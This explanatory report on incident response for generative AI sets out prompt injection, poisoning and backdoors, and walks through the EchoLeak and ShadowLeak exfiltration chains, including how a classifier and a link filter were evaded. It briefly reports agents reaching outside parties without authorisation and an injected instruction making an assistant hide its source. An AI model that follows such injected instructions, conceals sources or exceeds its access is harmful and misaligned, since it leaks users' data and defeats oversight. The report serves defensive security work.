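# Telling attacks on generative AI systems apart from conventional cybersecurity incidents

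## What an attack on an AI system is, and what it is not

A generative AI system, such as a chatbot, office assistant or coding agent, is software built around a model that produces text, images or code in response to input from people and other programs. An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that uses the system's inputs, data, model or tools to make it do harm or leak data. Attackers can also break into the computers around the system by older means, such as stolen passwords and malware, and the system can do damage without any attack. Incident responders have to work out which of these has happened, and the first symptom is often the same.

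In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs a sales assistant built on a language model, which produces text, or instructions for software, from the text it receives. The assistant reads the company's mail and can send messages. One morning a manager notices that the assistant emailed the full customer list to an outside address overnight. The security team scans the servers and laptops and finds no malware.

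The first guess about the cause of the leak matters because it guides the response. Suppose the cause was an email with hidden instructions. Responders who suspect a stolen password will reset passwords and search login records while that email stays in the inbox, where the assistant may read it again. Responders who suspect a simple error will adjust the assistant's settings and close the ticket. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a thief has the assistant's mail credentials, the thief can keep sending emails while the team spends the day reading chat logs.

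### What an incident responder does

In the United States, the standard guidance on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), defines an event as anything observable on a computing asset, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. Incident handlers determine whether an adverse event is a cybersecurity incident, which often takes further analysis. They also collect evidence, set priorities, limit the damage, look for the root cause and restore operations.

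The guide arranges this work under six functions. In Govern, Identify and Protect, the organisation prepares by setting policy, learning what systems and risks it has, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, in which staff find and analyse a possible attack, act on it and restore what it damaged. The organisation applies lessons to all six functions as soon as it learns them. The 2012 revision described a cycle of phases for a separate team. Nelson and colleagues explain that this no longer fits because incidents are no longer relatively rare, and recovery, which usually took a day or two then, now often takes weeks or months.

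The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry document, applies the same six functions to AI and adds AI-specific tasks to each. Under Identify, for instance, an organisation keeps an inventory of its datasets, models and prompts, and under Respond it may replace a misbehaving model with an earlier, safe copy. In the analysis between Detect and Respond, the organisation determines whether an incident is an attack on the AI system or an ordinary break-in.

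This report uses three terms from conventional security throughout. An indicator of compromise is a trace that suggests someone has broken into a system, such as a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) or a network address or domain that earlier attackers used. Endpoint detection is software that watches a computer's processes, files and connections for signs of attack. A SIEM (security information and event management) is the central system where a security team collects logs and runs alert rules.

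In the case of the customer list, all three may raise no alert, because the company's own software sent the message from the right account through the usual mail server. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned of this sort of gap. They said that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection, an attack in which text steers the model.

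### How an AI application handles one request

Suppose a salesperson types, "Go through last night's supplier emails and answer the routine ones." The application combines this message with other text to form the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. The context begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the application's operator ("You are a sales assistant. Be polite. Never discuss discounts."). The application may add memory, meaning notes it saved from earlier sessions. It may also carry out retrieval, which means searching a document store and adding the relevant documents, such as the current price list, to the context.

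The model then produces a tool call, which is a text request for other software to do something, in this case to open the inbox. The model cannot open the inbox itself, so ordinary software carries out the request with whatever account and permissions the company has granted, and adds the emails it fetches to the context. The model processes the longer context and issues another tool call, perhaps to look up an order, and then another to send a reply. A language model that uses tools in this way to take several steps towards a goal is called an agent.

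Guardrails are filters or rules, placed at various points along the route, that block certain inputs, outputs or actions. For example, one might stop any outgoing message that contains more than fifty customer addresses. If the company has set up its logging well, it also has a trace, the linked record of every step from the salesperson's message to the last tool call.

The weak point is the context, where the system prompt, the salesperson's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of text. Markers can show who wrote which part, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but that is a learned tendency, and nothing enforces it the way an operating system keeps one user out of another's files. If a supplier's email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up the customer list and send it to a certain address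 "for verification", the model may comply. Every step it then takes uses legitimate software and permissions.

### The main ways to attack it

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives the example of MathGPT. This prototype used the model GPT-3 to write Python code that solved maths problems, and then ran the code. Researchers entered a prompt that made the model write code to print the application's secret settings. This gave them an API key, a credential that one program uses to call another.

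In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads, as in the supplier's email. OWASP describes a demonstration against OpenAI's Operator, an agent that browses the web for its user. The attacker hid instructions in a web page that the agent visited, directing it to take private data from a site where the user was logged in and send it elsewhere. The demonstration did not depend on a software bug.

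Poisoning means planting data in a training set, document store or memory so that the AI system later misbehaves. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of fake reviews that train a model to favour certain products. Poisoning can overlap with indirect injection, as when an attacker plants an instruction in a document store and the assistant later retrieves it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger is present. For example, a secret phrase could make a content filter pass harmful material as safe. Without the trigger, the model can behave normally, so routine testing may well miss the backdoor.

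In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a large number of queries and uses the replies to build an imitation of it. The Coalition for Secure AI puts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, under the same heading, but the two have little in common for a responder. A thief who uses a stolen password to copy the weights from a server leaves the traces of a conventional intrusion.

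### Four kinds of incident

The customer list could have left the company in four ways, and each stands for a class.

- An *attack on an AI system*: hidden text in a supplier's email makes the assistant send the list.
- A *conventional intrusion*, which works through software flaws, stolen credentials or malware, whatever the target: a thief obtains an employee's password by a phishing email, logs in and downloads the list. It would still be a conventional intrusion if the thief used the password to get into the server that hosts the assistant.
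- An *AI-operated attack*, on any target, in which an AI model does work that a human attacker would otherwise do: the thief has an agent write the phishing emails, try the passwords and search the files.
- An *AI failure without an attacker*, meaning harmful or wrong behaviour that nobody provoked on purpose: the assistant confuses two suppliers with similar names and attaches the wrong file.

One incident can belong to more than one of these classes, because attacks on AI systems and conventional intrusions are distinguished by how the attacker gets in, while AI-operated attacks are defined by who or what carries them out. For example, a thief might use a stolen password to reach the document store and plant an instruction there for the assistant to retrieve. That incident is both a conventional intrusion and an attack on an AI system. If the thief's own AI agent planted the instruction,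 it is also an AI-operated attack.

The same incident can be an AI failure for the company running an agent and an intrusion for the organisation whose systems the agent reached. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, among the outside parties that AI companies' agents reached without authorisation during training or evaluation in 2026.

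Raunak and Cihon (2026), both NIST staff, propose a coarser division in *AI Incident Management*. They separate "AI under attack", where the AI is the object, from "AI-induced incidents", where it is the subject. Their definition of an attack comes from the playbook that CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, released to help companies and governments share information about AI incidents. The first category includes both prompt injection and the compromise of the cloud servers that an AI system runs on. The second includes both a state that uses AI accounts to run hacking operations and a chatbot that makes things up. These broad categories may suit people who write guidance, but a responder has to look for different evidence in each of those cases. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, slides from Google's trust and safety team, uses a different division and groups prompt injection with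 AI-enabled phishing as "AI-connected" cyber incidents.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The figure is a poor guide to the present because it predates ChatGPT and nearly all agents, and it covers only incidents that reached the press, where an embarrassing output probably gets noticed more readily than a quiet theft. TechTarget also quotes Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as expecting at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions to come from oversharing, unacceptable use or misguided AI behaviour inside the organisation. Neither figure can establish what happened to the customer list, but both are reasons for a responder to consider that there may have been no attacker.

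### Competing definitions

Organisations that count or report incidents need a definition, and the ones on offer disagree about both the attacker and the harm.

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 US statute. It covers anything that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or the system that holds it, whether the danger is that someone reads it, alters it or makes it unavailable. It also covers actual or imminent violations of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. The definition mentions neither AI nor an attacker, although every example in the guide involves an attacker.

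The OECD's page *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard". The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) adds that use includes deliberate misuse and that financial loss counts as harm to property. A prompt injection that a guardrail stops at the last moment is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but it could be an incident under NIST's because of the word "imminently".

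OWASP calls the OECD's definition the most useful but uses a broader one. Its guide covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes", such as a data leak, a biased lending decision or a car crash. Because this definition is so broad, the guide needs separate criteria, arranged by layer of the system, to tell AI incidents from cyber incidents.

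The narrowest definition appears in *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It requires that someone compromise an AI system, or the data and tools it can reach, through "AI-specific attack vectors that are not identifiable with traditional security systems". The article points out that such attacks need no malware or stolen credentials, and that tricking a chatbot into revealing another customer's data looks like any other successful request at the network level. This describes the opening case well. But the definition should not require that traditional security systems be unable to identify the attack, because an attack would then stop counting as an AI incident once an ordinary security product could detect it.

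The table applies the four wordings to four events. Only OWASP has itself classified any of them, the last.

| Event | NIST: cyber incident | OECD: AI incident | OWASP: AI incident | Cloud Security Alliance article: AI security incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the assistant send the customer list | Yes | Yes, once harm follows | Yes | Yes |
| A thief downloads the list with a stolen password; no AI involved | Yes | No | No | No |
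| The assistant sends the list to the wrong supplier by mistake | Yes | Yes, once harm follows | Yes | No |
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates the refund policy | No, on the ordinary reading | Yes, if the chatbot was an AI system | Yes | No |

The last row is a real case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to in its answer, customers could not claim the rate after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest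 and fees (Rivers, 2024).

The case can fit the OECD's definition because a customer lost money, and OWASP uses it as the first example in its guide. The Cloud Security Alliance article's definition excludes it because nobody attacked anything. NIST's definition is a little harder to apply. The case could arguably fall under "violation of law", but NIST's guide covers only adverse cybersecurity events, and a wrong sentence about fares is probably not one.

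The Air Canada chatbot may not have used generative AI, although OWASP says that it "hallucinated" the policy, meaning that it made the policy up as language models sometimes do. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may have given pre-scripted replies triggered by keywords. If so, a person wrote the wrong sentence, and this well-known example of a chatbot hallucination may not be an AI incident under any of the four definitions. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't have to settle the question, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

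## Why standard indicators of compromise miss these attacks

The security team found no indicators of compromise when it scanned its servers and laptops after the customer list leaked. An indicator helps only if the attacker leaves the same trace at one victim after another and a sensor can record it. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes both requirements. Defenders must be able to extract the indicator from the traffic, file or log where it occurs, and then match it to later activity.

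Indicators of compromise work when an attack reuses something recognizable and security tools can check for it. Malware usually meets both conditions, so once one company finds a malicious program and shares its hash, others can block the same file within hours. Text hidden in an email to manipulate a model often meets neither, because the attacker may reword it for the next victim, and tools that monitor files, logins and connections don't check what the text would make a model do.

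### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. The appendices included long lists of the group's domain names, and many defenders set about searching for them. In *the pyramid of pain* (2013), a blog post, the security analyst David Bianco argued that almost nobody was using the indicators effectively. Mandiant had also described how the group's tools behaved, which the group would have found much harder to change, and he saw little discussion of that. He ranked traces by the trouble an attacker has when defenders detect and block them, from least to most:

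- *Hashes.* An attacker who changes a single bit of a file gets a new hash.
- *IP addresses*, the numbers that identify machines on a network. Attackers can switch them with very little effort.
- *Domain names.* The attacker has to register and pay for a new one, and it may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.
- *Network and host artefacts*, such as a misplaced space in the name that a program gives to web servers. The attacker has to work out what gave the program away and alter it.
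- *Tools.* The attacker has to find or write another program and learn to use it.
- *Tactics, techniques and procedures*, meaning the attacker's way of working, whatever the tool. The attacker has to learn new habits or give up.

Paine and colleagues add that indicators higher up the pyramid are less precise. A match on a hash is almost never wrong, but administrators may routinely use a technique that attackers also favour. Identifying techniques also takes analysts far more work. In January 2023 AlienVault, a public exchange for threat information, held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type and 631 profiles of attacking groups.

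### A ransomware attack beside a prompt injection

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. The FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026), an advisory written with CISA, South Korea's police and other agencies, describes a variety called Gunra that first appeared in April 2025. The steps below come from attacks on several victims, so any single attack may not include all of them.

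The attackers mostly get in through known flaws in firewalls and in VPN devices, which let staff connect from outside. At one victim they logged in to a VPN administrator's account with its default credentials. They then downloaded a tool from their own server to keep a connection open. They ran a program on domain controllers, the servers that check an organisation's logins, to extract scrambled passwords, which they used to get into other machines. They worked mainly between 10 pm and 6 am, deleted access logs and cleared their command histories.

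Before encrypting anything, the attackers copied out documents, databases and emails. They sent material from at least one victim, up to tens of terabytes, to the file-sharing service Mega. The ransomware program then searched every drive from A to Z, encrypted the users' files and left a ransom note in each affected folder.

Even here, no single sensor catches everything. The FBI found that the encrypting program produces no observable network traffic, so a network monitor would miss the most destructive step. But endpoint detection can pick up a process that rewrites thousands of files, and the network monitor has a good chance of catching the terabytes of data leaving the network. The attackers have to get past several sensors at several steps. The agencies also published their indicators as files that other organisations can load directly into their own tools.

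The table sets these traces beside those of the hidden text in the supplier's email.

| Step | Gunra ransomware | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Exploit traffic to a VPN device, or an unusual administrator login | An email of ordinary text |
| Running the attack | New programs and processes on servers | A normal request to the model; no new program |
| Gaining permissions | Extracted passwords; night-time logins to further machines | Nothing, because the assistant already has the permissions |
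| Finding data | A program that goes through every drive | A lookup under the assistant's own account |
| Taking data out | Large uploads to a file-sharing service | One email or web request, perhaps a few kilobytes |
| Hiding | Gaps in logs and command histories | Perhaps an instruction not to mention the email |
| Final effect | Encrypted files and a ransom note in each folder | Often nothing that a user would notice |

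The injection leaves evidence. The email is still in the inbox, and the application may have logged the lookup and the outgoing message. But each record looks like the assistant's normal activity, and an analyst would probably examine them only after starting to suspect the assistant.

### How the injection gets past the sensors

**The payload is ordinary language.** Many scanners look for signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from earlier attacks. An attacker who alters malware to avoid a signature has to keep the code working, but one who rewords a sentence only has to keep its meaning. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that the possible phrasings are essentially unlimited. The file type doesn't help identify an attack either, because even a plain text file can carry an indirect prompt injection (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft adds that detecting injections with certainty, rather than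 estimating their likelihood, remains an open research problem.

**The application acts under its own valid identity.** A thief with a stolen password usually logs in from an unfamiliar device or address, which identity monitoring can flag. An assistant hijacked by prompt injection already has an account, so it needs no new login. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker tricks an assistant into sending phishing links to its user's colleagues. The messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

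**The network traffic is normal.** In the example from Meghnagi and colleagues, the chatbot that gives away another customer's data sends its reply with code 200, which web servers use to signal success. A network monitor does not assess what the reply means. In a post on incident response for AI, Microsoft contrasts what ordinary security tools collect (network traffic, logins, file changes and running processes) with the signs of an AI incident, such as odd patterns in a model's output or a jump in user complaints. Organisations that collect only the ordinary security data may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

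**These attacks don't have to write anything to disk.** Endpoint detection has little to monitor, because injected text enters the context, influences the model's output and is gone when the request ends, unless the application keeps a record. Many applications record little. Microsoft says AI systems have strong privacy defaults, including minimal logging and short retention, which leave investigators with less evidence.

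**The same text may work once and then fail.** Analysts often test a suspicious program by running it on an isolated machine, and if it does something malicious, they can publish its hash with confidence. This method is less reliable for prompts. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, a malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next, so one harmless test does not show that an email is safe, and testing it properly takes many runs.

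**Planted data can take effect long after it arrives.** Microsoft's *That helpful "Summarize with AI" button* describes companies that hide instructions behind buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that as a memory, it may recommend the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation. Customers can search for such links in Microsoft's security product, but the raw records go back only up to 30 days, so the record of the click may be gone by the time someone questions a recommendation. A list of known bad domains would not have helped, since every company Microsoft found doing this was a real business.

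### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee an email. They reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May, and it became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline and the defences that failed.

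*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that preceded EchoLeak, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. That attack required the user to click the link, while EchoLeak only required the employee to ask Copilot a question. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products.

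The attack began with a text email that read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft had a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to stop injections before they reached Copilot. Ravia reports that the email's wording was enough to get past the classifier. The attacker could send the email from any address. Reddy and Gujral assume that ordinary spam filters would have delivered it, so that point is less certain.

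The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message. The researchers made this more likely by covering many common office subjects in one long email. Once the email was in the model's context alongside internal material, its instructions directed the model to choose the most sensitive item and put it in the web address of an image in the answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter did not catch a less common way of writing them.

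Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser would try to fetch this one. A rule on the Copilot page allowed images only from listed addresses, many of them Microsoft's own. The researchers found that a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

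There is no known victim whose records could show how this attack looked to a security team, so the entries in the next table are inferences from how the attack worked.

| Stage | Mail filter | Endpoint detection | Network monitor | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Text from an outside sender, no malware | Nothing unusual | Ordinary mail traffic | A received message |
| Copilot retrieves it | Nothing | A browser or Office program in normal use | Encrypted traffic to Microsoft | The employee's question, and the email if the log lists retrieved items |
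| The model puts data into an image address | Nothing | Nothing, because the model runs on Microsoft's servers | Encrypted traffic from Microsoft | The answer with the odd address, if the log keeps full answers |
| The browser loads the image | Nothing | A browser loading an image | A connection to Microsoft Teams; the attacker's address only if the company decrypts web traffic | Probably no separate entry |

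Only someone reading a detailed audit log could connect the email to the leak. The nearest thing to a standard indicator, in the last row, is a request to that Teams service with an unfamiliar outside address inside it. This is a network artefact, halfway up the pyramid. A company that decrypted and stored its web traffic could have searched for such requests after Ravia published the route, but Microsoft had closed the route by then. An attacker who lost that route might have found another. The researchers had also found one through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, although it required the employee to accept an invitation first.

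No customer is known to have suffered an EchoLeak attack. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Ravia does not explain how Microsoft established this, but Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data, so it could check far more than any customer.

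Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install and no outdated version to search for. Responders often start with that search after a software flaw is announced. In *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft also told customers that they didn't need to do anything about another Copilot flaw that could disclose information.

A related attack called ShadowLeak could leave a company with even less evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers used an email with hidden instructions against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which they had connected to a Gmail account. The agent searched the inbox and visited the attacker's web address with the data attached. Because the visit came from the provider's systems, the user's browser and the company's endpoint detection might have had no record of it. The provider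 fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

### Where standard indicators still work

EchoLeak needed a Microsoft web service to get the data out, and many other attacks on AI systems depend on ordinary software at some point. Standard indicators work as well for those steps as they do anywhere else.

Standard indicators can still catch some attacks on AI systems, most clearly those that put malicious code inside a model file. Companies often download models that other people have trained. Some file formats store the model's weights along with instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, which the loading program carries out. An attacker can add other instructions, for instance to download malware. The result is a conventional intrusion delivered through a model file. Defenders can share the file's hash, and when the code runs, endpoint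 detection can flag any processes it starts or connections it opens.

A backdoor in a model's weights is much harder to find with standard indicators of compromise, because it starts no process of its own. If the publisher's original already contains the backdoor, the downloaded copy will still match the publisher's hash.

A hash mismatch shows that the file differs from the reference copy, whether through tampering or a faulty download, but it doesn't show what kind of incident this is. OWASP lists a mismatch as a sign of both AI and conventional compromises. An intruder with access to the server could have damaged the file or replaced the model with a backdoored version, so the responder has to find out what changed and who had access.

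OWASP also lists unauthorised use of API keys and remote logins to the servers among the conventional signs. A stolen key may be used from an unfamiliar address or for an unusual volume of requests, even if the thief wants the model. Someone who breaks into the server that hosts the assistant will often leave the same kinds of traces as the Gunra attackers.

Known bad addresses remain useful too. If the hidden text makes the sales assistant send the customer list to a domain on a block list, the company's mail gateway can stop the message without analyzing prompts. This block works only when the attacker reuses an address that defenders already know and the traffic passes through the company's own systems. In ShadowLeak, the traffic did not pass through those systems.

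A match on an indicator is therefore good evidence that some part of the incident is conventional. The absence of a match is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's tools would raise an alert in 80% of password thefts like the one in the opening case, in 10% of prompt injections and never when the assistant simply makes a mistake. If there is no alert, the odds of an injection over a theft rise by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), while the odds of an injection over a mistake barely change (a factor of 0.9). The clean scan therefore gave the security team some reason to doubt that a thief took the list, but almost no help in deciding whether hidden text had misled the assistant or it had confused two suppliers with similar names.

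### Can a prompt be an indicator?

If an attack consists of words, defenders might collect the words. OWASP argues that prompts themselves become indicators of compromise, so responders should examine the phrasing of inputs as well as system logs and network traffic. Roccia (2025), in *Generative AI Breaches*, a conference talk, proposes the term "indicators of prompt compromise" (IoPCs) and describes four kinds:

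- attempts to manipulate the model, such as injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules
- abuse of its legitimate functions, such as requests for malware or for help with deceiving people
- formats, phrases or structures that recur across many prompts
- abnormal or unexpected outputs

A user who asks a company's chatbot for malware may be preparing an attack on somebody else, and an abnormal output may occur without any attacker. In Roccia's scheme, software compares prompts with written rules and an analyst reviews the matches, which is sensible because a match could mean many different things.

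Microsoft has already published such an indicator of compromise for the "Summarize with AI" buttons. It covers any link whose pre-filled prompt contains words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative" or "citation". Microsoft's researchers had reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The indicator meets both conditions for a useful indicator. Mail systems and web proxies already record the prompt because it is part of a web address. The wording recurs because website owners can get the buttons from free tools that generate them, and because these companies wanted publicity and had little reason to vary it.

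The keyword list is still easy to get around. Microsoft advises users to watch for phrases like "always" and "from now on", but neither is in its published indicator, so a prompt that relied on them could go undetected. Innocent links can also match, such as one that asks for a summary of an article about the future of farming. A match shows only that someone sent or clicked a link. Whether the assistant saved anything depends on the product and the date, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

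Rephrasing hurts exact matching the most. Adding a single comma to a prompt changes its hash, which puts prompt hashes at the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. Keywords keep working longer but cause more false alarms. Defenders can also compare texts by meaning, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close two lists are. But Ravia reports that altering characters in a text could lower its similarity to the original to 0.7 in one OpenAI embedding model, where identical texts score 1. That was lower than the score for "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The researchers expected a language model to understand the altered text anyway. They were studying how to get an email retrieved, but a detector that used the same embeddings would have the same weakness.

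A looser rule, such as "flag any email that asks for confidential files", would catch more variants but also flag a lot of normal office mail. The EchoLeak email was hard to classify because its instructions could plausibly have been meant for a person.

The exact wording of an attack is still useful during an incident. Once responders find the supplier's email, they can search every other mailbox for the same sentences and remove the copies before the assistant reads them. In its post on incident response, Microsoft recommends blocking known bad inputs within the first hour, but calls lists of such inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution" because attackers adapt.

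An attacker would find the sequence of events hardest to change. Willison attributes these leaks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. For Ravia, the central warning sign in EchoLeak was that an email from outside the organisation directed the model to information beyond the email itself. An attacker can rewrite the email or find another way to send the data out, but the theft still requires outside text to make the assistant handle internal data. This indicator is at the top of the pyramid and has the drawbacks of that level, because legitimate work can follow the same sequence. An assistant that answers suppliers' questions about orders, for example, routinely looks up internal data in response to outside emails. To tell an attack from a legitimate request, a responder needs to know which text was in the context, what the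 assistant looked up and where the result went.

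## What to record before an incident

Responders investigating the leaked customer list will want to know what the model read, who wrote it, what the assistant did next, whose identity it used and which version was running. The text in the context is gone once the request ends, so the company must set up a way to save it beforehand. The company can also use these questions to decide which fields to log, since a field that helps answer none of them costs money and may expose personal data for no benefit.

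The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve attributes to log. Meghnagi and colleagues set a minimum of five: prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and the identity behind each interaction. The table sorts eight of the Coalition's attributes by the question they help answer and adds fields that are easy to forget.

| Question | On the Coalition's list | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model read? | Prompt, retrieved documents | The full context, hashes of retrieved text, memory entries |
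| Who wrote it? | Identity, for the user's own message | Sender or last editor of each document, origin of each memory entry |
| What did the assistant do? | Output, tool calls | Tool arguments and results, memory writes, guardrail decisions |
| Under whose identity? | Identity | Both the user and the assistant's own account |
| Which version was running? | Model name and version | System prompt version, tool definitions, sampling settings |
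| In what order? | Timestamp, trace or session identifier | The step that started each step |

### What the model read and who wrote it

An application that saves only what the user typed will miss an indirect injection, because the user typed something harmless. The log should hold the whole context as the application sent it to the model.

An identifier is the minimum a log can record for a retrieved document, but it is little help if the attacker later edits or deletes the document. A hash shows whether the stored text has changed since the model read it. The application should compute the hash from the exact passage it gave the model, since retrieval often supplies only part of a file. Nobody can recover the wording from a hash, so the company should also keep a copy of any text from outside the company, such as emails and web pages.

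The Coalition's list has no field for a document's author, although the classification of an incident can depend on who wrote the document. An instruction to send out the customer list is probably an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. If a colleague wrote it for another purpose and the assistant applied it in the wrong place, there may have been no attacker.

Memory needs its own record because weeks can pass between cause and effect, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons. If each memory entry includes the identifier of the request that created it, a responder can trace an odd recommendation back to the click that caused it. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends tracking which user inputs end up in training data, which would help responders find the source of a poisoned model's behaviour.

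### What the assistant did and in whose name

Because a model's output can vary even for the same input, the Coalition considers it essential to keep the raw output. In EchoLeak, an image address carried the stolen data, and a log of the text on the employee's screen might not have included that address.

A record of a tool call needs the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. If an entry contains only "send email", investigators can't tell from it who received the message or what was attached.

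The log should record every guardrail decision, including those that let something through. The Coalition suggests that investigators ask whether anyone bypassed a guardrail. If the log records only blocks, they can't tell a guardrail that ran and found nothing from one that never ran.

Many assistants act for a person but log in to other systems with their own accounts. A customer database may then record only that "sales-assistant" looked something up, not which employee asked for it. The application has to record both the employee and the account the assistant used.

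Ordinary software should write all these entries, and the assistant should not have permission to change them. Otherwise an attacker could tell the assistant to leave an email out of the log, much as the EchoLeak email contained instructions for Copilot to leave that email out of its answer.

### Which version was running

If the assistant began attaching the wrong files the morning after someone rewrote its system prompt, the timing would suggest a failure without an attacker. The company could see that connection only if it had kept a dated copy of each version of the prompt. The same applies to the tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does. Meghnagi and colleagues include tool poisoning among the attacks to prepare for.

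An application that requests "gpt-4" may get an answer from a particular dated release, so it should log both the model name it requested and the name of the release that answered.

Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses words. The best known is temperature, and a higher value makes the output more varied. Responders need these settings to rerun the request under the same conditions.

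### Fields that are weak evidence

The Coalition's other four attributes are token use, response time, confidence score and drift. An analyst can use them to find a request worth reading but can learn little from them about its cause.

A jump in the use of tokens, which are words or parts of words, can come from someone copying the model through its answers or from an employee pasting in a long contract. Response times rise when attackers overload a system, but also when the provider has heavy traffic. Drift measures changes in inputs and outputs over many requests, so it can't explain a single request.

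The confidence score is the easiest to misread. The Coalition suggests that a very low score can signal uncertainty or an attacker's influence, and that an unusually high score on manipulated input could reveal an attempt to evade the model. If both low and high scores can point to an attack, the score alone is weak evidence of one. A language model's score usually reflects how probable its own words were, given the context, so a model that fluently follows a hidden instruction could receive a very high score.

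### How a trace links the steps

An agent's work leaves entries in several systems, and a trace links them. When a request arrives, the application creates a trace identifier and passes it to every later step. Each step, called a span, also has its own identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. Software can collect the spans of one trace and arrange them as a tree.

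OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for such records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, retrievals and tool calls, among others, and names the fields of each. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in version 1.42.0. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, they still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August 2026. Field names may therefore change when a company updates its logging software, and a saved search for the old names would then find nothing.

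By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions record the type of operation, the model, the token counts and most sampling settings. A company has to opt in to record the system prompt, messages, tool arguments, tool results, search queries and retrieved documents, which OpenTelemetry leaves out because they are often large and sensitive. Even when a company opts in to recording retrieved documents, the log may hold only an identifier and a relevance score for each, because the conventions require nothing more. The conventions also have no model-call fields for user identity, guardrail decisions or system prompt version, so a company has to add these itself.

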